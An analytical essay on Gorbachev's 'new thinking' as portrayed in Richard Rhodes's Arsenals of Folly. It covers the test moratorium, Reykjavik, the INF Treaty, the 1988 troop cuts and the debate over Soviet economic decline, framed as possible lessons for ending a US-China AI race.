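# Gorbachev's "new thinking" in Richard Rhodes's Arsenals of Folly as a model for ending an AI race

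## What Rhodes argues and what "new thinking" meant

*Arsenals of Folly* (2007), by Richard Rhodes, is a history of the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. It is the third of his four books on nuclear weapons, the first of which, *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, won a Pulitzer Prize. Its central figure is Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985. Gorbachev's foreign-policy doctrine, "new thinking", held that in the nuclear age a country must seek security by political means and share it with its adversary. Within a few years the two governments were cutting arsenals that they had spent four decades building. Their history can help people who hope to slow the AI competition between the United States and China consider whether one leader's change of mind, backed by concessions, can end a technological race.

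Deterrence is the policy of preventing an attack by threatening unbearable retaliation. Both superpowers relied on it. In a talk at the Carnegie Council in New York, Rhodes estimated that they held 50,000 to 70,000 nuclear weapons between them by 1985 (transcript in Rhodes, Rosenthal and Myers, 2007, *Arsenals of Folly*). Both sides were also ready to launch on warning, which left ten to fifteen minutes to decide after an alarm. In the same talk, he told a story he got from Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. An officer telephoned Brzezinski in the middle of the night to report 200 incoming Soviet warheads, then called again to say there were 2,000. The alarm was false, because someone had put a training tape into the computer.

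In March 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a shield against ballistic missiles that would use lasers and particle beams in space. A country that can stop retaliation can strike first without fearing it, so its rival has a reason to build enough missiles to overwhelm the shield. In *A Somber Trip Down Memory Lane*, a review of Rhodes's book in Arms Control Today, the arms control historian John Newhouse recalled that European governments and most orthodox American strategists expected this spiral.

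That November NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the run-up to a nuclear attack. Accounts differ on how close it came to causing a real one. According to the summary of Rhodes's *Arsenals of Folly* on Stanford University's website, the Soviet military came very close to launching a first strike. In the book itself, Rhodes writes more cautiously that the Soviet side "may or may not have believed a NATO attack was imminent" (quoted by Newhouse).

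### Why the arsenals grew

Rhodes told the Carnegie Council that he wrote the book to find out why the United States and the Soviet Union built so many nuclear weapons when a few would have been enough. Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defence secretary, had told him that neither he nor Kennedy would have accepted any decision that led to even one bomb falling on an American city. Rhodes found similar statements from every Soviet leader after Stalin. In 2007, China had about twenty intercontinental missiles. A Chinese graduate student told Rhodes that this was enough because half of them might not get through, and ten would be plenty.

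If leaders knew this, something else must explain why they built thousands of nuclear weapons. Part of Rhodes's answer is a "category mistake". Since nobody could find a real military use for nuclear weapons, officials came to treat them much like conventional ones, where having more than the enemy is usually an advantage. His example is Paul Nitze, later a leading American arms negotiator, who helped to survey bomb damage in Japan after the Second World War. Nitze compared Hiroshima and Nagasaki with the firebombed cities and concluded that atomic bombs were not much more destructive than a large incendiary raid. Rhodes thinks Nitze overlooked that one aircraft with one bomb had done the work of a whole fleet, and that the bombs of 1945 were small by later standards.

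Fear and domestic politics drove the rest of the buildup. Rhodes's example of the politics is the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile. McNamara's staff calculated that about 300 warheads could destroy as much of the Soviet Union as anyone would need to destroy, then doubled that to 600 in case half of them failed. The Air Force asked for 10,000, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff cut this to 3,000. Kennedy could have chosen 600, but he chose 1,000 because he had campaigned on a nonexistent "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour and felt he could not settle for 600.

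The Minuteman story is the most persuasive part of the argument because it shows a clear gap between the military calculation and the final number. The category mistake explains less than Rhodes wants it to, since some of the build-up had a reason, whether or not it was a good one. By Rhodes's own account, American bombs in the late 1940s made up for four to five million Soviet soldiers in Eastern Europe. And a planner who hopes to destroy the enemy's missiles before launch needs a force that grows with the enemy's. This leads to a race even though the planner has not confused nuclear weapons with ordinary ones.

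Newhouse's favourable review puts more emphasis on Washington's internal politics. Like Rhodes, he describes a group of officials, including Richard Perle and Paul Wolfowitz, who pushed missile defence and helped skew intelligence estimates so that they overstated the Soviet threat. Newhouse thinks Rhodes breaks little new ground but argues with "force and clarity", and he agrees that Gorbachev tried harder than anyone else to stop the race. But Newhouse himself calls most of the same officials "resourceful, messianic, and irrational", so his agreement is weak evidence that a less sympathetic historian would accept Rhodes's account.

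### Gorbachev's question

Gorbachev had made his career in agriculture, and he came to office wondering why a country so rich in resources could not feed itself. In Rhodes's account, he learned that no Soviet leader had ever questioned the defence budget. The arms industry submitted its figure and the general secretary approved it. Gorbachev wanted the money for other things, but to cut the budget he had to challenge the assumption that the United States was going to attack.

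Gorbachev had travelled in Western Europe and toured Canada's farm country, and he could not see why nations with so much to lose would start a war. Having reached that view, he could reject weapons proposals. In Rhodes's retelling, he would ask the official who brought one, "Comrade, are you planning to start a war with the United States?"

This reasoning overlooks that Western countries had so much to lose from a war partly because the Soviet Union could destroy them. Gorbachev commanded tens of thousands of warheads when he stopped expecting an attack. A leader with a weak arsenal would have taken a much larger risk by acting on the same belief.

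His public words were also more cautious than the anecdote. The main text is his report to the 27th Congress of the Soviet Communist Party on 25 February 1986 (CPSU Central Committee, *Политический доклад Центрального Комитета КПСС XXVII съезду Коммунистической партии Советского Союза*, 1986). He said that modern weapons leave no state any hope of protecting itself by military and technical means alone, however strong its defences. In the translation that Rhodes uses, security was increasingly "a political task" and "can be resolved only by political means". Security between the Soviet Union and the United States could only be mutual, he said, because frightened governments behave unpredictably and each new weapon system shortens the time that leaders have to think in a crisis. It followed that neither the arms race nor a nuclear war could be won, and that both countries would be safer with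 the lowest possible balance of forces than with the highest.

Yet in the same speech Gorbachev warned that plans for a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union existed and that the country had no right to ignore them. He called the United States the locomotive of militarism. The Los Angeles Times' *Highlights of Gorbachev Talk to 27th Congress* quotes him as saying that militarism was becoming "the ugliest and the most dangerous monster of the 20th Century". In *The 27th CPSU Congress* (1986), written that April, the CIA judged that the congress had strengthened Gorbachev's position but was not the decisive break with the past that some had predicted. That was a fair reading at the time, because Soviet leaders had praised peace for decades and speeches are easy to make.

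A year later, Gorbachev (1987) sharpened the doctrine in *Speech given by the General Secretary of the Central Committee*, telling an international forum in Moscow that "one cannot build one's own security at the expense of that of others". He added two rules. Where forces are unequal, the side that is ahead should reduce its forces, and the side that is behind should not build up. Governments also should not wait for trust before they cooperate, because trust comes from doing things together. "Everyone must begin with himself", he said. These rules are much more demanding for a superpower than the general principle, because it must give up a lead and act before it feels sure of the other side.

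### Common security and its sources

According to Rhodes, Gorbachev realised that a country can be secure only when its enemies are secure, so it has to meet their security needs to meet its own. This idea, usually called common security, was older than Gorbachev's time in office.

When a government adds missiles for its own protection, its rival can count the missiles but cannot see the motive. The rival assumes the worst and either adds missiles too or keeps its existing ones ready to launch at shorter notice. The first government has spent money and is less safe, because it now faces more weapons and has less warning. *Policies for Common Security* (1985), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), makes the general point that no country can get lasting security simply through its own decisions about its own forces, because its safety also depends on how potential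 adversaries react. The reason to make unilateral cuts, meaning cuts made without waiting for the other side to agree, is that they can also change how the adversary reacts.

The phrase "new thinking" has a precursor in the Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955, in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned that hydrogen bombs endangered the whole species. "We have to learn to think in a new way," they wrote, in the text reproduced by the Nuclear Museum. They added, in a passage excerpted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, that people had to stop asking how to give military victory to the group they preferred.

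The manifesto also called on scientists to meet. According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, a Soviet delegation attended a preliminary gathering in London that August, and the first Pugwash Conference took place in Nova Scotia two years later. The Pugwash meetings brought eminent American and Soviet scientists together and gave Soviet experts a place to hear arguments about nuclear danger that did not come from their own government.

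The term "common security" entered the debate in 1982 with the report of an independent commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme. The commission wrote that international security requires "a commitment to joint survival" instead of threats of mutual destruction, a line that the campaign Common Security (2022) later took up. The International Peace Bureau's *Common Security* lists the commission's principles: all nations have a legitimate right to security, none can achieve it through military superiority, and restraint is necessary as an expression of national policy. Palme presented the findings to the United Nations in June 1982 (Palme, 1982, *Statement by Mr. Olof Palme*).

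Gorbachev may have got the idea from Palme. A press notice for the 2022 campaign, Scoop's *Common Security 2022* (2022), credits Palme's report with helping to inspire both Gorbachev and Reagan, though campaigners have an obvious interest in that claim. The report's principles and the 1986 speech do match closely, down to the rejection of superiority and the demand for equal security, and they are less than four years apart. Gorbachev himself told the Moscow forum that his government had reached its conclusions by questioning itself, not because of Western pressure. But he was clearly listening to people outside the Soviet government. In the same speech he praised the scientists' movement against nuclear weapons and replied directly to a Dr Lown, who had urged him to extend a Soviet pause in nuclear testing.

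Rhodes opens the book with the Chernobyl reactor accident, but Gorbachev had changed his mind before it happened. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, two months after the Party Congress, and demonstrated something he had already said. In the 1987 speech he called the accident a tragedy of "relatively local proportions" and compared it with the universal one towards which the arms race was pushing everybody.

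### Whether extra weapons bring an advantage

Rhodes's argument depends on the premise that surplus warheads are useless. If a larger arsenal helps a government win disputes short of war, the government gives up that advantage when it cuts the surplus.

In support, Rhodes cites *Terror without Deterrence* (1984), in which the political scientist Jacek Kugler examined extreme international crises since 1945. Kugler found no substantial change in how nuclear and non-nuclear nations dealt with each other, and no evidence that nuclear weapons had made relations among the three largest nuclear powers more stable. Across conflicts such as the Berlin airlift, the Soviet invasion of Hungary and the Vietnam War, states with nuclear weapons lost about as often as they won.

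The win-loss record suffers from selection bias because it counts only the quarrels that became crises. Suppose a hundred quarrels arise between a nuclear state and states without the bomb. In eighty, the weaker government sees the danger and gives way before the quarrel becomes a crisis. In the other twenty, the weaker side cares enough to stand firm, and the nuclear state wins ten. A researcher who counts crises will see that the nuclear state won half and report that the bomb made no difference, although its owner got its way in ninety of the hundred quarrels. The real proportions are unknown and may be very different, but a win rate among crises cannot reveal them.

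The objection weakens Rhodes's argument less than it first seems to, because Kugler's first test is about having nuclear weapons at all. Rhodes needs to show that the ten-thousandth warhead adds nothing to the first few hundred. His best evidence is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when by his count the United States had several hundred ballistic missiles and the Soviet Union had four that could reach America from its own territory. McNamara told him that this lead did not make Washington bolder, because even one Soviet bomb on one city was too many.

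Soviet officials drew the opposite lesson from Cuba. After agreeing to withdraw the missiles, their negotiator warned his American counterpart that the United States would never do this to them again, and the Soviet Union then built up its military for some 25 years. Soviet officials believed that inferiority had put them at a disadvantage. Nitze held that dominance at the highest level of violence gives an advantage at every level below it. Rhodes repeated this argument to the Carnegie Council and conceded that, for negotiations, it "may well be true". This is a large concession because, if Nitze was right, a superpower that cuts its arsenal may weaken its negotiating position.

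Gorbachev (2011) wrote that he strongly disagreed with critics who treat the Cold War's "long peace" as proof that only nuclear weapons prevent a major war. In 1987 he had argued that deterrence can raise the risk of conflict, because a government that relies on threats must sometimes act on them to be believed. Fogarty explains why the historical record cannot settle whether deterrence kept the peace. No superpower war has happened, so nobody can test the theory directly, and before 1914 people could have credited alliances and the balance of power with keeping the peace in much the same way. Lebow and Stein, in *Deterrence and the Cold War*, complain that the debate has had "a distinctly theological quality".

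Countries can make deep cuts without settling that debate, as long as a few hundred warheads deter about as well as many thousands, which even a firm believer in deterrence can accept. Abolition, which both Gorbachev and Rhodes wanted, requires much more. In 2007 Rhodes was following a group of former American officials who had proposed steps towards eliminating nuclear weapons. He doubted that two of its leading members, Henry Kissinger and Sam Nunn, believed the world could ever get to zero, although both backed the steps.

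## How Gorbachev's concessions worked, from Reykjavik to the troop cuts

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for one superpower to begin disarming without a treaty. His book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* advised that superpower's government to announce that it wanted to reduce tension, then take a series of small steps on a public schedule. The rival should be able to check each step, and no step should weaken the government's ability to retaliate. The government would invite the rival to respond in kind, but it would take the announced steps either way and continue for some time without an answer. If the rival reciprocated, the next steps could be larger. If the rival took advantage, the government would resist on that point and then return to the schedule.

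### The test moratorium

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, five months after taking office and on the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. This unilateral step fits Osgood's scheme well. He first promised a pause until the end of the year, then extended it through 1986. He had some reason to expect the United States to stop testing too. Nikita Khrushchev had halted Soviet tests in 1958, and President Eisenhower had joined him five months later, according to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*.

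Reagan did not join. His administration said publicly that verification had to come first, and in December 1985 the White House pointed to its standing invitation for Soviet experts to bring their own instruments and measure an American test (Reagan Library, 1985). In July 1986 a Gorbachev adviser, Evgeny Velikhov, arranged for an American environmental group to set up seismic stations around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The physicist Frank von Hippel describes this as a dramatic demonstration of Soviet openness (von Hippel, 2026, *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*), but the United States went on testing.

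By December 1986 senior Soviet officials had counted 23 American nuclear tests during the Soviet testing moratorium. In a secret memo, *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1986), they told the party leadership that the moratorium had been politically valuable but that more restraint might harm Soviet security. They proposed to resume testing only after the first American test of 1987, so that Washington would take the blame. The United States tested on 3 February, and the Soviet Union followed three weeks later (Owens, *U.S. Nuclear Testing*, 1987).

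The pause hurt the Soviet weapons program less than it seemed to. NATO specialists believed that the Soviet Union had already finished the tests it needed for its two new intercontinental missiles, according to a newsletter quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*. The United States was still developing new warheads. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Why the U.S. Must Test Nuclear Weapons* gave as its main objection to joining the moratorium that the Soviets could go without tests for a year or two but the Americans could not. So a Soviet leader who only wanted to delay American weapons would also have had good reason to offer the moratorium.

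### Costly signals

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that a government that wants to show peaceful intent has to do something a hostile government would be unwilling to do. He calls such an act a costly signal.

Suppose an American official thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the Soviet Union is peaceful. She believes a peaceful Soviet government would make a certain military cut with probability 0.8, and a hostile one with probability 0.1. The chance that the Soviet Union is peaceful and makes the cut is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The chance that it is hostile and makes the cut is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. Once she sees the cut, only these two possibilities remain, so her estimate of the chance that the Soviet Union is peaceful should rise to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or about 0.77.

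If a hostile government would also make the cut with probability 0.8, the two possibilities become 0.24 and 0.56, and her belief stays at 0.3. It stays there even if the cut is a large sacrifice. A sacrifice persuades only if it would hurt a hostile government more than a peaceful one, and in 1985 few people in Washington thought a pause in testing met that standard.

### Reykjavik

In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the year 2000. Many American officials dismissed this as propaganda, but declassified records in the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016) show that Reagan welcomed it. That September Gorbachev asked Reagan for a quick meeting, and they met in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October.

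Gorbachev told the officials preparing the Soviet position that it had to take American interests into account. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) reports that he was ready to make concessions, though his Politburo colleagues warned him not to use that word in the talks. The American briefers expected little beyond preparation for a later summit, and one predicted that Reagan would have to "smoke" Gorbachev out.

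By the last afternoon the two sides had exchanged draft texts, which survive in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986). Under both drafts, the two countries would stay in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the 1972 agreement limiting missile defences, for ten years. They would halve their strategic weapons, those able to reach each other's territory, in the first five years. Gorbachev wanted to eliminate the rest in the next five. The American draft would have eliminated only ballistic missiles, leaving the bombers.

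Reagan then asked whether they meant to get rid of every nuclear weapon, including battlefield ones. Gorbachev replied that they could say that. According to the Soviet record, George Shultz, the American secretary of state, said, "Then let's do it" (National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*, 1986).

The bargain failed over SDI. Gorbachev wanted to confine testing of the missile shield to the laboratory for the ten years. Otherwise, he said, the United States could have a shield ready to deploy just as the Soviet Union finished destroying its missiles. Reagan wanted to keep whatever testing the ABM Treaty allowed, but the two governments disagreed about what it allowed. Reagan compared SDI to keeping a gas mask after a ban on chemical weapons, and he offered to share the shield. Gorbachev did not believe him. During the overnight staff talks,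 the Soviet adviser Georgy Arbatov had told the Americans that their plan required "an exceptional level of trust".

Rhodes puts much of the blame on Richard Perle, then an assistant secretary of defence. Rhodes told the Carnegie Council that when Reagan asked his advisers, all but Perle urged him to take the deal and settle the ten-year question later. Perle told him that the deal would destroy SDI. Rhodes adds that Perle did not believe in SDI himself and valued it as a way to prevent arms control. Arms Control Wonk (2014) likewise describes Perle and his superior, Caspar Weinberger, as looking for ways to rule out agreements. But Reagan hardly needed persuading. In the transcript he says repeatedly that he had promised Americans he would not give up SDI, and Rhodes concedes that Reagan heard what he wanted to hear.

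Gorbachev also held out for limits on testing Reagan's missile shield, which he may not have needed. His scientists had told him that the Soviet Union could defeat a shield cheaply with decoys and extra warheads. By 30 October, the new Soviet position allowed tests in the air and at ground sites but still banned them in space. Reagan had already refused to give up tests in space in the last minutes at Reykjavik, when Gorbachev offered to sign if he would. Savranskaya and Blanton therefore overstate how close the two leaders were when they write that Gorbachev had largely accepted Reagan's formula by 30 October, too late for a deal.

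The two sides signed nothing at Reykjavik, and Gorbachev complained that the Americans had made no major concession. Rhodes argues that the summit still succeeded because neither side could withdraw its offers, but Washington did withdraw some. Reagan's follow-up directive left out what he and Shultz had said about abolishing nuclear weapons, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that even eliminating ballistic missiles would require large increases in spending on conventional forces. By May 1987 the United States was offering to stay in the ABM Treaty for seven years instead of ten. Most of what remained from Reykjavik was Gorbachev's knowledge of how far Reagan might go.

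### The missile treaty

After Reykjavik, the Soviet Union still refused to make an agreement on medium-range missiles without one on strategic weapons and SDI. In February 1987 a group of prominent Americans, including Henry Kissinger, visited Moscow and told Soviet officials that linking the issues would not produce a deal. Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev then wrote a memo urging him to separate them. According to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), Yakovlev argued mainly from American politics. He wrote that the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, had weakened Reagan, and that only a bold Soviet move could produce a treaty before Reagan left office. He also wanted good news to offset the Soviet nuclear tests that were about to resume.

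The Politburo agreed on 26 February, the day of the first new Soviet test. By dropping the condition unilaterally, Moscow gave up its main bargaining lever against SDI, though the scientists' advice suggests that the lever was worth less than it had seemed at Reykjavik. Negotiations on the missiles could then progress again.

The INF Treaty that followed was an asymmetric concession, a negotiated deal in which one side gives up more than the other. It abolished both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles (889 intermediate-range and 957 shorter-range), while the United States destroyed 846 (677 and 169). The Soviet missiles included 239 new SS-23s, which Moscow said could fly only 400 km and so fell outside the treaty's range. Shultz insisted on including them. Gorbachev gave way, and many Soviet officers never forgave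 the decision. Gorbachev complained to Shultz that October that the Americans were trying to "squeeze as much as possible out of us".

The deal was better for Moscow than it looks from the totals. American missiles in Western Europe could hit Soviet territory within minutes, while the Soviet missiles in the treaty threatened America's allies but not America itself. Soviet leaders considered these American weapons the most threatening, and the Soviet military supported the treaty despite its anger over the shorter-range missiles. Gorbachev was also accepting and enlarging an offer Reagan had made in November 1981, to cancel the American deployment if Moscow dismantled its own missiles.

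Inspection probably did more than the numbers to change American minds. In March 1987 the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, and the Soviet government surprised the Americans by accepting and was even willing to go further than they were. This comes close to Kydd's definition of a costly signal, because a government that planned to hide missiles would lose far more from inspections than one that planned to destroy them. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, thought the new Soviet position became a symbol of growing trust. In 1988, however, the US Navy refused on-site checks of its sea-launched cruise missiles, which helped delay the next treaty, on strategic weapons, until 1991.

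### The troop cuts

The Soviet Union had far more tanks and troops in Europe than NATO did, and American officials repeatedly raised this. When Kissinger visited Moscow in 1987, he cited the imbalance as a reason not to abolish nuclear weapons. In June 1986 the Soviet government had proposed that both alliances cut their conventional forces in Europe by a quarter, but it received no reply. In late October 1988 Gorbachev decided to cut Soviet forces anyway.

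In *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session (Excerpts)*, delivered on 7 December, Gorbachev (1988) announced that the Soviet armed forces would shrink by 500,000 people, about a tenth of their strength, within two years. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary by 1991, and Soviet forces in those countries would be cut by 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks. The tank cuts would total 10,000. The National Security Archive (2018) lists all of them as withdrawals from Eastern Europe, but the speech puts only half there.

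The choice of units mattered as much as the number. Gorbachev also promised to remove assault landing troops and river-crossing units with their equipment, which an army needs to advance across Europe but mostly doesn't need for defence. Moscow then said foreign observers and journalists could watch the troops leave (Los Angeles Times' *The World*, 1988). The cuts were public, easy to check and too small to leave the Soviet Union exposed, much as Osgood had advised. A British minister told Parliament a week later that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, would still have about 2.5 times as many tanks and artillery pieces as NATO, down from about three times (Hansard, 1988).

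American intelligence had not expected Gorbachev to cut 500,000 troops unilaterally. Two weeks before the speech, analysts had judged in an official estimate that Moscow would prefer to trade reductions with NATO. Douglas MacEachin, a senior CIA analyst, told senators on the day of the speech that anyone who had predicted such a cut would have been told they were "crazy". If analysts thought the Soviet Union they knew would almost never do this, the announcement should have changed their view of the country considerably.

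Some did change their minds, but the new administration moved slowly. President-elect George H. W. Bush met Gorbachev on the day of the speech and said he would need a little time to review the issues. They did not meet again for a year. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, later called the speech largely rhetorical and feared that good feelings would weaken Western resolve.

This is consistent with the arithmetic of signals. If an official begins with only a 0.05 chance that the Soviet Union is peaceful, the same cut raises her belief to about 0.30, where the first official started. She may also doubt that a hostile government would find the cut hard to make. Some American analysts thought that Moscow wanted a breathing space and would return to its old behaviour once its economy recovered. If a hostile government would make the cut half the time, the first official's belief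 rises only from 0.3 to about 0.41.

The National Security Archive blames Bush's pause for the loss of at least a year of arms reductions. It may be right about the lost time, but its view relies partly on Politburo notes and the diary of Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev, which nobody in Washington could read in 1988. Cautious Americans also had reason to want more than a speech, because Gorbachev was still hiding important facts. He told the Politburo that November that the Soviet Union spent more than twice as much on its military as the United States. If this became public, he said, "all our new thinking and our new foreign policy will go to hell".

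Western voters were quicker to respond. On the day Gorbachev spoke, the Italian defence minister complained to Paul Nitze that parliaments were "becoming infected with the sense of diminished threat" and that it was getting hard to defend military budgets. At home, Gorbachev had kept the full numbers from the Politburo and left most of the military out of the decision. The Archive links the officers' resentment to the attempted coup against him in August 1991.

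Rhodes told the Carnegie Council that an agreement on equal conventional forces in Europe marked "the real end of the Cold War", because NATO no longer had to fear that the Warsaw Pact could overrun the continent. The record partly supports him, but parity better explains why NATO felt safe enough to disarm than why the Cold War ended. Soviet conventional strength was the standard American objection to deep nuclear cuts, and Gorbachev's UN speech was the first serious answer to it. But Rhodes dates the agreement to 1989, when the talks only began. Governments signed the treaty in November 1990, after the Berlin Wall had fallen, Germany had reunited and most of the Warsaw Pact's communist governments had gone. Gorbachev had helped to make this possible by saying in the same speech that every country should be free to choose its own system, without exceptions.

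### What lasted

Washington eventually answered unilateral steps with its own, and sometimes it went first. In autumn 1991, with the Soviet Union breaking up, Bush withdrew almost all American tactical nuclear weapons, the short-range ones meant for the battlefield. Gorbachev responded by removing nuclear weapons from the Soviet ground forces. That October he also stopped nuclear tests again, after public protests in Kazakhstan. Von Hippel recounts that this time Congress responded, voting in September 1992 to end American testing. Gorbachev had made much the same gesture in 1985, but Washington no longer feared Moscow in the same way.

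The world had 70,374 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,187 today, according to Oppenheimer and Ruiz (2026) in *A Reykjavik For Our Time*. That is a fall of about 83 per cent, and most of the warheads cut were American or Soviet. The agreements have not lasted as well as the cuts. The United States left the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019, after Russia tested a cruise missile with a range the treaty banned. Von Hippel adds that the Trump administration also wanted to match China's land-based missiles, which the treaty did not cover.

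New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, leaving both arsenals without numerical limits for the first time since May 1972. Replacing a dismantled warhead takes time and money, but the United States can expand its deployed force without building new warheads because it kept some in reserve, along with spare capacity on its missiles. Von Hippel estimates that it could fairly quickly double the roughly 1,700 strategic warheads it deploys.

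## Whether Soviet economic decline explains the retreat

On the economic-decline reading, Moscow gave up the arms race mainly because it could no longer afford it. The American political scientists Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) made the fullest case for this view in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*. They did not deny that ideas mattered, but they complained that dozens of scholars had credited ideas with ending the Cold War without first working out how much choice the economy left Soviet leaders. If it left very little, almost any leader would have adopted something like new thinking.

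### The case from decline

The Soviet economy grew quickly from the 1920s to the 1960s, apart from the war years. Growth slowed steadily after 1960, and the growth rate halved between 1975 and 1980. In the ten years before Gorbachev took office, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster, according to CIA estimates that probably overstated Soviet performance. The CIA also estimated that Soviet output peaked relative to American output in 1970, at 57 per cent. Growing one point a year slower than its rival would take a country from 57 per cent of the rival's output to about 52 per cent in a decade.

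Brooks and Wohlforth argue that this lag, though hardly a collapse, hurt Moscow more than a similar lag behind Germany had hurt Britain before the First World War. Britain had several rivals, which also competed with each other. The Soviet Union was trying to overtake one main rival, which was backed by most of the world's other advanced economies. A leading country can decline for a long time and still be first, but a challenger that starts to fall back eventually has to give up the challenge.

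The technology gap was wider than the gap in output. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers and the United States made about 8.7 million. Soviet officers worried about the conventional weapons that American microelectronics would soon make possible. By the early 1980s some wanted a crash programme like the one that had built Soviet missiles and hydrogen bombs in the 1950s, but the economy had been growing at its fastest then and had since slowed.

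Western companies were also starting to share the cost of research across borders. One study of information technology and biotechnology found that firms formed an average of 6.5 new partnerships a year in the early 1970s and 271 a year in the mid-1980s. Soviet firms had no part in this. Moscow did not legalise foreign investment until 1987, and Western governments restricted what their companies could sell to it. Espionage did little to make up for this. Vladimir Putin, a former KGB officer, recalled that agents grew frustrated because Soviet industry could not use the industrial secrets they stole. A milder foreign policy might lead Western governments to loosen their restrictions, so even officials who cared mainly about military power had a reason to want one.

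The allies were expensive too. Moscow sent energy and raw materials to Eastern Europe and received goods often too poor to sell elsewhere. In 1986, the world price of oil, the Soviet Union's most important export, roughly halved. The drop left less money for everything else, but it came too late to explain why Gorbachev changed course, since he had stopped nuclear tests the previous summer. The Soviet Union even ran a small balance-of-payments surplus in convertible currencies in 1986, before a $2.3 billion deficit in 1987.

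### How heavy the defence burden was

Estimates of the military's share of the Soviet economy differ by a factor of more than three. Oleg Baklanov, the party secretary for the defence industry, wanted to protect its budget and put the share below 12 per cent of output, though he later allowed that it might have been 15. The CIA estimated 15 per cent for 1980. Yegor Ligachev, a conservative member of the Politburo, recalled 18 per cent of national income, and Gorbachev's figure was 20. Rhodes gives about 40 per cent of national product, twice the highest of these. Brooks and Wohlforth also give roughly 40 per cent, but as a share of the state budget, and Rhodes's number may come from confusing the two.

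Even the lower estimates of Soviet military spending are very large. Brooks and Wohlforth put it at 15 to 20 per cent of output, at least four times the American share. At 20 per cent, halving the military budget would have freed a tenth of the country's output. It would also have freed scientists, because by Gorbachev's account military research took 20 of the 25 billion roubles the country spent on science.

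### Whether Reagan's build-up broke the economy

The Soviet slump began in the mid-1970s, years before Reagan took office, so his military build-up cannot have caused it. The build-up could still have made the slump worse by forcing Moscow to spend more, and there is some evidence for this. The military's share of Soviet output rose in the early and mid-1980s, and Gorbachev put higher military spending into the five-year plan for 1986–90, although his predecessors had held its growth down.

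Neither fact shows that SDI caused the increase. A share of output can rise simply because output stalls. Brooks and Wohlforth think Gorbachev expected faster growth to pay for the weapons in the plan and saw the arms industry as the key to higher productivity. He also had little reason to match Reagan's shield, which his scientists thought would be cheap to defeat.

In *Gorbachev and Perestroika*, the Oxford political scientist Archie Brown (2010) calls it a myth that the American build-up left Moscow no choice but to seek peace. He cites Politburo transcripts from 1983 and 1984 as evidence that Reagan's harsh speeches and rising defence budgets strengthened the hard-liners. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought that American toughness nearly always had the opposite of its intended effect. Rhodes similarly said at the Carnegie Council that Reagan succeeded once he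 stopped simply adding to the defence budget and turned to personal diplomacy.

A weaker version of the claim holds up better. Even if SDI had not yet cost the Soviet Union much, Gorbachev's fear of what American technology would later cost the country gave him a strong reason to negotiate. On 4 October 1986, a week before Reykjavik, he told the Politburo that the Soviet Union would lose another round of the arms race because "we are already at the limit of our capabilities".

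### Whether another leader would have done the same

The replies to Brooks and Wohlforth mostly accept that the Soviet economy was in trouble. Robert English (2002), in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, faults them for neglecting other causes, above all the new thinkers around Gorbachev. He says decline was necessary for the Soviet reforms but not sufficient, and describes most of the old leadership as content to "muddle through indefinitely". Brooks and Wohlforth quote both passages in their answer to him.

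English also argues that the ideas came first. A 2001 review of his book *Russia and the Idea of the West* in the magazine *America* outlines his history of the new thinkers, reform-minded specialists who worked in research institutes founded in the 1950s and 1960s, after Stalin's death. The institutes predate the slump of the mid-1970s by a decade or more.

Brown adds that decline does not force a government to make peace. He writes that there was "no economic crisis in 1985", only stagnation. Official figures put growth in 1984 at 2.7 per cent, while the CIA and unofficial Soviet estimates put it closer to zero. North Korea has survived much worse. Brown also points out that the United States had a far greater military advantage in the 1950s and 1960s, and that Moscow responded by arming faster. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a country whose economy is growing fast can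 expect to catch up, and by 1985 Soviet leaders no longer expected to.

Brown's best evidence concerns the other people who might have led the country. Historians know from transcripts, memoirs and interviews the views of everyone who had a vote in the Politburo in March 1985, and Brown finds that only one of them was a reformer by disposition. In a later article, *Mikhail Gorbachev* (2021), he argues that none of the others would have brought in democracy or told Eastern Europeans that they could choose their own system.

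That argument is convincing about elections and Eastern Europe, but less so about weapons. A leader can refuse to hold elections and still want fewer tanks. According to Brooks and Wohlforth, the economic programme preferred by conservatives such as Ligachev emphasized cutting the cost of the Soviet Union's position abroad even more than Gorbachev's did.

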